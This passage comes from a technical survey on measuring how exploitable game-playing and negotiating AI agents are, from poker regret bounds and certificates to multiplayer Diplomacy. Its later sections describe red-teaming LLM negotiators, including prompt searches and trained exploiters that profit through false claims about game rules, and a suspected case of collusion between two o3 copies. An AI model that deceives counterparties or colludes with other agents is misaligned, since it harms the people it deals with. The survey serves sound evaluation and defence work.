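where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the player's best and worst payoffs, $|\mathcal{I}_i|$ is the number of information sets and $|A_i|$ is the largest number of actions at any of them. So regret does approach zero, but the formula is hopeless as an estimate. Their largest abstraction of limit hold'em had 57.3 million information sets, and they ran two billion iterations. If half of the information sets belong to each player, the formula allows a regret of about 53,000 big blinds per hand, in a game where nobody can lose more than 24.

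Zinkevich and colleagues also prove a tighter bound for poker, but they measured the finished policy's exploitability directly. It was only 2.2 mbb/h within the abstraction. They warn that this figure doesn't cover opponents who play outside the abstraction. Exploitability in the full game can be much higher. The least exploitable 2010 competition program that Johanson and colleagues measured in the full game had an exploitability of 135 mbb/h.

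Some abstractions carry a guarantee over to the full game. Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012), in *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall*, prove one for a class of abstractions in which players forget part of what they have seen. *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (2014) bounds a policy's regret in the full game by its regret in the abstraction, scaled up, plus terms for how much the situations it merges differ. Using the bound requires knowing those differences. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, judge that abstraction methods with guarantees are impractical for games as large as no-limit hold'em.

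### DeepStack's theorem

Moravčík and colleagues prove a bound on DeepStack's exploitability in the full game. If the value network's error is less than $\epsilon$ and the program runs $T$ iterations of CFR at each decision, its exploitability is less than

$$k_1\epsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

LBR failed to beat DeepStack, but a better exploiter might succeed. A small value for this expression would rule that out. The theorem also shows that the approach is sound in principle, because better value estimates and more iterations can bring the exploitability as close to zero as we like.

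The trouble is the constants. A more detailed version of the theorem covers a policy after $d$ rounds of re-solving, meaning $d$ occasions on which DeepStack recomputes its policy from the current position:

$$\frac{(d+1)\,k}{\sqrt{T}} + (2d+1)\,j\,\epsilon.$$

Here $j$ is the number of subgames at which the lookahead can end. A lookahead from the second betting round to the third has at least 49 such subgames, one for each card that could come next. With three rounds of re-solving, the second term is at least $7 \times 49\,\epsilon = 343\,\epsilon$. An error of only 3 mbb/h would give a bound above 1,000 mbb/h, which is more than a player loses by folding every hand.

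The first term is even worse. The constant $k$ is the payoff range multiplied by the number of information sets in the lookahead and the square root of the number of actions. A single public state after the flop contains 1,176 possible hands, and payoffs span a range of 400 big blinds. With four actions and 1,000 iterations, $k/\sqrt{T}$ is already about 30,000 big blinds per hand.

Nobody knows $\epsilon$ either. The theorem requires a limit on the error in every situation that could arise, but Moravčík and colleagues report average losses on randomly generated situations. These averages were 0.034 of the pot for the flop network and 0.026 for the network used one card later.

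The program that played the matches also departs from the theorem's assumptions. To act at human speed, it considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and all-in, which voids the guarantee. It also carries forward values from self-play instead of the best-response values the proof requires, because the self-play values generally worked better in preliminary tests on smaller games. The argument that DeepStack is hard to exploit therefore still depends on its results against LBR and human professionals.

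### Certificates from part of the game

Zhang and Sandholm's certificates give an upper bound on exploitability without covering the whole game. They replace each unexplored part of the tree with a lower and an upper bound on the payoff a player can get there.

Suppose the opponent can either end the game immediately, paying the target 1 chip, or enter a long subgame in which the target always earns between 2 and 10 chips. The opponent does best to end the game, so the target is guaranteed at least 1 chip, and nobody has to explore the subgame. If the target could lose up to 10 chips in the subgame, the certificate would guarantee only −10 chips until someone explored further.

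To bound exploitability, let $L$ be what the target earns against a best response if every unexplored part pays the target its minimum. Then choose any policy for the other seat, and let $U$ be the most that anyone could earn against it if every unexplored part pays its maximum. The value of the game can't exceed $U$, so

$$\varepsilon_1(\pi_1) = v_1 - u_1(\pi_1, b_2(\pi_1)) \le U - L.$$

Checking the certificate takes time proportional to the explored part of the tree.

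Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm starts with only the root of the game tree. It solves the explored part of the tree twice, once with the lower bounds and once with the upper bounds, and then expands the unexplored nodes that players would reach if each were optimistic about the unexplored part. When optimistic players no longer reach any unexplored nodes, the algorithm has found policies with an exploitability of exactly zero.

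| Game | Nodes in the full game | Share explored | Share needed for the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-card Goofspiel, second player sees the first player's bid | 2.0 million | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Six-card Goofspiel, hidden bids | 2.0 million | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Five-card Goofspiel, hidden bids, random prize order | 8.5 million | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Leduc hold'em with 13 ranks | 3.6 million | 9.4% | 3.0% |

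Their version of Leduc hold'em allows unlimited raises, so the full game is infinite, and the table counts only nodes with at most 12 raises in a row. The algorithm never needed to search past that limit. An exact calculation could not have covered the infinite game, but in finite games with known rules, exact calculation now handles much larger games than these certificates do. Rudolph and colleagues' largest benchmark has more than 3,000 times as many states as the largest game in the table, and computing an exact best response in it takes 47 seconds.

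Certificates can be small in games without hidden information or chance. Schmid gives the example of alpha-beta pruning, the standard way for a chess program to skip moves that can't affect the result. With ideal move ordering, it examines roughly the square root of the number of possible lines of play. Go has about $10^{170}$ decision points, so even the square root, $10^{85}$, is too many to examine.

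Hidden information can remove even this saving. Zhang and Sandholm construct a repeated coin-matching game in which one player learns the other's choice after each round and the other learns nothing. They prove that any accurate certificate for this game must include almost the entire tree.

Another obstacle for a developer who already has a policy is that the algorithm certifies policies it produces itself. Zhang and Sandholm leave open how to find the smallest certificate for a given policy. Their general construction keeps every position that an opponent could reach against the target. A neural network policy typically gives every legal move some probability, so the construction usually keeps the whole game tree. The developer could leave out moves that the target rarely makes. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, ignoring a branch that the target enters with probability 0.001 loosens the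 bound by at most 0.002. But the developer can't leave out an exploiter's moves merely because they seem unlikely.

In a follow-up, *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (2020), the same researchers handle games they can access only by playing them on a simulator. They estimate the probabilities of chance events from the simulated games and widen the payoff bounds to allow for sampling error, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty. The certified gap shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of simulated games, and they prove that no method can do substantially better in general.

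They tested this on a Goofspiel game with 54,421 nodes and a Leduc game with 166,366. In both, they obtained nontrivial certificates from fewer playthroughs than the game has nodes. Their standard for "nontrivial" is low, requiring only that the bound on NashConv be below the full range of payoffs, which was 20 points in Goofspiel and 26 chips in Leduc.

### An opponent who knows more

We can also get an upper bound by giving the opponent information that the rules hide. The opponent can ignore this information, so having it can't reduce the most the opponent can win. The calculation may also become much easier, because an opponent who sees the target's cards doesn't have to infer them from the target's bets.

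The resulting bound can be useless, however. An opponent who sees each of the rock-heavy player's moves in advance wins every round, averaging 1 point per round. That is a valid upper bound on the player's exploitability of 0.25, but the rules already limit winnings to 1 point per round.

Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, tighten such bounds by charging the decision-maker for using the extra information. Let $r(a,\omega)$ be the payoff for action $a$ when the hidden outcome is $\omega$, and let $z(a,\omega)$ be the penalty. If the penalty costs a decision-maker without the extra information nothing on average, then the most that such a decision-maker can earn is at most

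$$\mathbb{E}_\omega\Big[\max_a \big(r(a,\omega) - z(a,\omega)\big)\Big].$$

In rock-paper-scissors, we can set the penalty to the actual payoff minus the move's average payoff. Paper averages 0.25 against the rock-heavy player. An opponent who sees rock coming and plays paper wins 1, but the penalty subtracts 0.75. Playing paper against scissors loses 1, but the penalty is −1.25, so subtracting it adds 1.25. After the adjustment, paper is worth 0.25 whatever the target does, rock is worth 0, and scissors is worth −0.25. Seeing the target's move no longer helps, and the upper bound is exactly 0.25.

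We used the answer to construct the penalty. Halving the penalty gives a bound of about 0.53, which is valid but loose. Brown and colleagues prove that there is always a penalty that makes the bound exact, and in practice people build penalties from approximate values. A trained exploiter's value network could supply these values, so the same training run might produce both a lower and an upper bound.

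Brown and colleagues obtained tight bounds with little extra computation in inventory control and option pricing. Finding a best response to a fixed target is mathematically the same kind of problem, but in no-limit hold'em the penalty would need to be accurate across far more varied situations. The method doesn't help against a deterministic Go program, because an exploiter that knows the program can already predict all its replies, which leaves no hidden information to reveal.

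### Why the problem is hard in general

Computing an exact best response takes time proportional to the size of the game tree, which can be exponentially larger than the description of the game. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but every extra move multiplies the number of possible games.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, studied how hard it is to find an optimal policy for a single agent. Finding a best response to a fixed policy is a problem of this kind. If the agent always sees the current state, the problem can be solved in time polynomial in its size, with all the states listed. If the agent sees the state only partly, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve such problems in polynomial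 time. The partly observed case is harder because the best action may depend on everything the agent has observed, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game.

According to *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, even without hidden information, some very compact descriptions of a decision process make it provably impossible to compute an optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the description.

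Under partial observation, there is probably no fast general algorithm for finding the best exploiter, even among policies with a short description. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that this restricted problem is complete for NP^PP, a class that includes all of NP. Even approximately optimal policies can be hard to find, which is the subject of *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011).

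These are all worst-case results. They make it unlikely that a general method could quickly certify any policy in any game, but they don't rule out exact measurement in a particular game. Limit hold'em has hidden cards, and Johanson and colleagues still measured exactly how exploitable programs for it were by using the structure of the game.

### Certified bounds for learned policies

Recent work uses an exact procedure to certify what a learned model produces. In *CAP-DO* (2026), a trained model proposes actions to a double-oracle solver, which solves a game restricted to a few actions and then searches all the other actions for better replies. The solver accepts a solution only after checking how much each player could gain by deviating in the full game. On a benchmark small enough to enumerate, exploitability was at most 0.010 in 95% of cases, and the certified gap was at most 0.042.

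When the researchers checked only the attacker's side instead of both players, they wrongly accepted 8.6% of solutions with the better of two proposal models and more than 30% with the other.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* also separates the certificate from the learning. The certificate evaluates the strategy the solver produces, so it works unchanged with other regret-minimising methods, including those that use neural networks. This avoids the problem with DeepStack's theorem, whose bound depends on an error that nobody can measure.

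A guarantee about the learning process can be much weaker. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) studies games whose payoffs vary with a context and have to be estimated from data. It proves that, under standard assumptions, a modified form of exploitability shrinks at the same rate as it would if the true payoffs were known. But this doesn't give a number for a particular policy, and it concerns the average over contexts, so the policy could still be very exploitable in a rare context.

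In larger games, researchers generally do without upper bounds. *NashPG*, for example, reports exact exploitability only for Kuhn and Leduc poker. For its large games, it supplements its trained exploiters with matches of 1,024 games between finished policies.

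## From games to deployed agents: more players, mixed interests and changing policies

Every upper and lower bound so far assumes that the target has one opponent, and that whatever this opponent wins, the target loses. An agent that negotiates or trades for its user may face several others at once and may share some interests with them. Its developer may also replace it with a new version before anyone has finished testing the old one.

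### Games without a single value

Suppose three players each choose heads or tails at the same time. If one player chooses differently from the other two, that player gives each of the others 1 point. Otherwise, nobody gains or loses points.

If all three players flip fair coins, none of them can gain by switching to another policy. Half the time the other two players differ, and the switcher wins 1 point. The other half they match, and the switcher is equally likely to match them and score nothing or to lose 2 points. The switcher's average is zero, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if two players always choose heads, the third, still flipping a coin, loses 2 points half the time, or 1 point per round on average. The partners each gain half a point per round on average, and they don't need to communicate during the game.

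No policy can guarantee the third player more than −1, because the partners can always pick the side the player picks less often. In a two-player zero-sum game, the most a player can guarantee is also what equilibrium play earns. Here equilibrium play earns 0 but the player can guarantee only −1, so there is no single value to measure a loss against.

Equilibrium policies are also no longer interchangeable. "Everyone chooses heads" and "everyone chooses tails" are both equilibria, but a player who has learned the heads equilibrium loses 2 points every round when playing with two who have learned the tails equilibrium.

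Researchers usually measure what one deviating player can gain. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) defines exploitability with $N$ players as

$$e(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\max_{\tau_i} v_i(\tau_i, \pi_{-i}) - v_i(\pi)\Big],$$

where $v_i$ is player $i$'s average payoff and $\pi_{-i}$ means that everyone else plays the target policy. If the payoffs always add up to a fixed total, the values $v_i(\pi)$ do too, so the researcher only has to measure what the exploiters earn. In other games, someone also has to measure what the target earns among copies of itself.

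This formula measures how much a newcomer could gain in a population of copies of the target. A deployed agent may instead be the only copy, facing several hostile players. In the coin game, the formula gives the coin-flipping policy an exploitability of 0, although two players working together can take 1 point per round from it.

### Exploiters in seven-player Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They write their moves in secret, and all moves take effect at once. Players usually need each other's support to advance, so they form and break alliances. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk to each other. A single turn allows between $10^{21}$ and $10^{64}$ combinations of moves.

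Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) trained agents by three methods in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, then placed one exploiter among six copies of each agent. In iterated best response (IBR), each round trains a policy to beat the latest one. In the other two, FPPI-1 and FPPI-2, each round trains a policy to beat a mixture of all the earlier ones. An exploiter that did no better than the copies would score 1/7, or 14.3%.

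The exploiter searches one turn ahead. It samples the other six players' moves from the target's policy a few times and considers a limited set of its own moves. A neural network estimates the value of each resulting position, and the exploiter plays the move with the highest average value across the samples.

Anthony and colleagues built two versions of the exploiter. The "few-shot" exploiter took its candidate moves from a network that imitates human players and its value estimates from a separate training run. The strongest exploiter they found also considered moves the target would make, and it used the target's value network. The table shows how far above 1/7 each exploiter scored.

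| Target | Few-shot, 1 sample | Few-shot, 4 samples | Strongest, 1 sample | Strongest, 4 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBR | 0.008 | 0.129 | 0.160 | 0.341 |
| FPPI-1 | 0.107 | 0.262 | 0.177 | 0.364 |
| FPPI-2 | 0.021 | 0.140 | 0.223 | 0.411 |

With four samples, both exploiters win the least from IBR. The few-shot exploiter wins nearly twice as much from FPPI-1 as from FPPI-2, but the strongest exploiter wins more from FPPI-2. A developer who chose between those two using only the few-shot test would probably have picked the more exploitable one. All the estimates were still rising as the number of samples increased, so even those in the right-hand column are probably too low.

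Few-shot exploitability fell during training, while the strongest exploiter's score hardly changed. The few-shot test is still useful because people learn to beat Diplomacy programs after only a few games, and the test gives some idea of how easily they could do so. But Anthony and colleagues warn that agents could do well on it without being good at the game, for example by all playing prearranged moves and uniting against anyone who deviates. One such agent playing with strangers would have no one to unite with.

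*Human-Level Performance* compares a trained exploiter with human experts. One target was the "blueprint", a network that imitates human play. An exploiter trained by reinforcement learning scored at least 54% against six copies of it, while the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention averaged 22.5% over 35 games against the same target. A simpler method, a one-turn search for the best reply to the blueprint's predicted moves, scored 69.3%, although the blueprint played less randomly in that test.

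The paper's main agent, SearchBot, adds search to the blueprint and takes at least a minute per turn, which was too slow for training an exploiter against it. The researchers instead trained a fast network to imitate SearchBot and trained an exploiter against the imitation, which scored at least 42%. The human experts scored 5.7% against SearchBot itself, well below the break-even 14.3%.

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* treats the 42% as a likely upper limit on what a similar exploiter would have scored against SearchBot. That is plausible because the imitation is a weaker player, but the figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on SearchBot's exploitability, since it comes from games against a different policy and a better exploiter might exist. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) sped up training enough to attack the search agent directly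 in a two-player version of the game.

### Exploiters in three-player Liar's Poker

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) tested an agent called Solly in a small version of Liar's Poker. Each of three players holds three digits from 1 to 3. They take turns either challenging or making a higher claim about how often some digit appears in the three hands combined. If both opponents challenge a claim, the player who made it can raise it once more or let it stand. Whoever made the final claim wins 1 unit from each opponent if it is correct and pays each of them 1 unit if it is wrong.

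The researchers trained a separate exploiter for each seat with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action. Each exploiter played a million steps against two frozen copies of Solly. Against a version of Solly saved after 10,000 training steps, the exploiters won about 1.0 unit per round, where the maximum is 2. Against versions saved after five million steps or more, they won about 0.25, with little difference between seats.

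Self-play made Solly much harder for DQN to exploit, though 0.25 per round is still a substantial weakness. In 100 rounds against pairs of former Wall Street traders with decades of experience at the game, Solly won 0.17 ± 0.15 per round. As in Diplomacy, results against strong human players did not show how much a trained exploiter could win.

Dewey and colleagues describe the 0.25 as a lower bound. They also tried an exploiter with hidden layers four times as large, but it won no more, so network size probably wasn't what limited the result. A different learning algorithm might still have won more.

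The exploiters worked alone, but another test hints at what partners could do. The researchers seated Solly with two copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Solly had beaten o3 by 9 units per 100 rounds in two-player games, but here it lost 3, while one copy of o3 won 15 and the other lost 12. The researchers suspect a subtle form of collusion. Both copies bid according to their hands and didn't account for bluffing, so each could infer the other's hand from its bids. Solly's loss is small enough to be chance, but two exploiters trained as a team might win far more.

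### When the exploiter's gain differs from the target's loss

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Against a player who always cooperates, an exploiter who defects therefore earns 2 more points per round than it would by cooperating, while the target earns 3 fewer.

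Suppose the target instead plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Over ten rounds, an opponent who always cooperates earns 30 points and one who always defects earns $5 + 9 = 14$. The best response is to cooperate nine times and then defect, for 32 points. The exploiter's gain over always cooperating is 2 points per round in a one-round test, but only 0.2 in a ten-round test. A test therefore has to last as long as the agent's interactions in deployment.

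A best response maximizes the opponent's own payoff, so it can also miss the opponent that does the most damage. The player who always defects earns 16 points less than by cooperating, but holds the target to 9 points instead of 30. A business rival might accept that loss. Testers have to decide whether they are worried about opponents who want to profit or opponents who want the target to do badly, because finding each kind requires a different search.

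In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained exploiters in a negotiation game with the same tension. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Their private rock-paper-scissors hands determine which player values the coins ten times as much as the other. Each player sends a message and then proposes how many coins to keep. The players earn the most in total if they tell the truth and let whoever values the coins more take them all.

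The exploiter was a language model with seven billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to maximise its own reward. It began to profit against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B after about 50 training steps and against GPT-5 nano after about 150. It sometimes made false claims about which hand beats which, and the larger models accepted them. Each run took about 56 hours on a single H100 graphics processor, and the GPT-5 nano run also cost about \$300 in access fees. The researchers did only one run against GPT-5 nano because their access was limited.

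Both targets ran at their low reasoning setting. The results may not apply to the same models at a higher setting, just as a Go program's losses at a few hundred visits may not predict its results with a deeper search.

Piche and colleagues also trained an agent to reward cooperation and punish greed. Exploiters trained against it by the same method ended up cooperating in all the averaged results, which cover eight runs of about 12 hours each. Because the method did exploit GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano, its failure here is stronger evidence that the agent is hard to exploit, but it could still have missed a small weakness. For example, an exploiter that learns only to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player misses the profit from defecting in the last round.

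Opponents could also reduce the agent's earnings. In the coin game, copies of it earned 41.6 per round when they played each other. Against separately trained greedy opponents, the agent earned 26.2, a drop of more than a third. Those opponents earned 30.0, which was also less than the copies earned. Piche and colleagues acknowledge that a worst-case guarantee is not straightforward to define in games like these.

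### Searching for profitable prompts

Testers can also search for an exploiter without training a model. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, searched over the written instructions given to an opposing language-model agent. Their program generates variations on a set of instructions, plays each variation against the fixed target, keeps those that earned the most and repeats. It uses only the opponent's profit, so it doesn't need the target's weights or action probabilities.

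They tested six models in four economic games, including a bargaining game in which two players divide 100 points. Each player has a private cost of 30, so a deal leaves 40 points of surplus between them. Without a deal, both get zero. The table shows average surplus over 20 games played after the search finished.

| Target | Opponent before the search | Opponent after the search | Target after the search |
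|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 |

Before the search, all six models looked equally sound because they split the surplus almost evenly. After it, all six lost points on average, although they could have scored zero by refusing every deal. An opponent who took all 100 points would have a surplus of 70, so the 65 won from GPT-OSS-120B is within 5 points of the maximum. Many of the successful messages used ordinary bargaining pressure or false claims about how the game worked.

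GPT-5.2 gave up the least to its opponent, but Kimi-K2 had the smallest loss. The two players' surpluses add up to 40 when they make a deal. In GPT-5.2's games the sum averages 26, so it made a deal in 13 of the 20 games and lost about 20 points in each. Ranking the models by the opponent's winnings would hide those losses, because the games without a deal lower the opponent's average.

The researchers then had each target summarise its worst games as a short list of rules, which they added to its instructions. With these rules, the targets earned between 1.55 and 9.30 points against the same opponents. Beating an old exploiter is a weak test of a defence, as KataGo's repeated patches showed. Wang, Politi and colleagues report preliminary evidence that most of the repaired targets also did well against newly optimised opponents, but that a minority of cases needed further rounds of repair.

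An expensive model with no special training is a poor substitute for such a search. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a buyer trained to bargain with a language-model seller obtained more than three times the surplus of the best reasoning models without that training when the seller was abusive. A test that uses only models without such training as opponents could therefore badly underestimate how much the seller can be made to give away.

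### Several attackers, or one with many accounts

*Profit is the Red Team* uses one opponent at a time. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) puts a group of hostile language-model agents into a simulated market. The researchers wrote six versions of the attackers' instructions, basing each revision on the previous version's failures. One early version had little effect because the honest agents trusted the public record of trades over unverified claims. The most effective version combined misleading messages with trade proposals that wasted the honest agents' capacity, and it cut their utility by 13.3%. A larger search than these six hand-written attempts would probably find a more damaging attack.

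In an online market, one participant can act as a coalition by using several accounts. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) studies fraud by a single language-model agent that runs many seller identities and posts differently worded but equally fraudulent listings. A test that gives the exploiter only one account can't measure this threat, however long it runs.

### Access, adaptation and updates

Exploitability is too pessimistic a measure for many deployed agents, because most opponents see only the agent's replies and may have few chances to experiment. Suppose a prompt search runs for ten rounds, with 20 candidates per round and ten negotiations per candidate, for a total of 2,000 negotiations. If an attacker can attempt only 50 a day without being noticed, the search takes 40 days, and a developer who updates the agent every month will change it before the search ends.

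An attacker with a copy of the agent faces no such limit. Anyone can download GPT-OSS-120B, practise against it privately, and then try the resulting attack on a business that uses the same model. The business's instructions and tools may block the attack, but the attacker needs far fewer live attempts to learn whether it works. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* also describes an exploiter that starts from the target's networks, which requires access to them.

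Attackers may have more time and better tools than the tester. They can also spread the cost of a search over many victims. The \$300 in access fees for the GPT-5 nano exploiter comes to 3 cents per negotiation if someone uses it 10,000 times.

The attacker also needs only one profitable weakness, so the tester has to find them all. If an agent has ten weaknesses and the tester has an independent 90% chance of finding and fixing each, the chance that at least one remains is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. The attacker still has to find a remaining weakness, which may be difficult if the tester searched thoroughly.

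How to test an adaptive agent depends on how it adapts. An agent that changes its behaviour within a conversation, as tit-for-tat does within a game, still has a fixed policy, so an exploiter can train against it. If the agent remembers earlier conversations, the exploiter has to train over the whole series, because a trick that works once may make every later deal worse for the exploiter. Retraining the agent produces a new policy to test, and so does changing its instructions, tools or reasoning setting, even if the underlying model stays the same.

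After an update, rerunning the old exploiters is a quick way to check whether known weaknesses have returned. Finding new weaknesses requires a new search against the updated agent. Researchers who study attacks on language models' safeguards similarly advise testing defences against attackers who adapt to them.

### Reporting a failed search

A tester who finds no exploiter can responsibly report what the search covered, including the amount of computation, the number of training runs, the access to the target, the actions open to the exploiter, and the date and exact version tested. With several players, the report should also give the number of exploiters and whether they could coordinate. If the players' interests are mixed, it should give the exploiter's gain and the target's loss.

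For Piche and colleagues' reciprocating agent, the statement might be: "In 2025, we trained one opponent at a time against a frozen copy of this agent, in ten-round games, using one reinforcement learning algorithm. In eight runs of about 12 hours each on one H100, the opponents learned to cooperate and did not profit at the agent's expense." Someone who planned to use the agent in a three-way negotiation, or had since retrained it, could tell that the test didn't cover their case.
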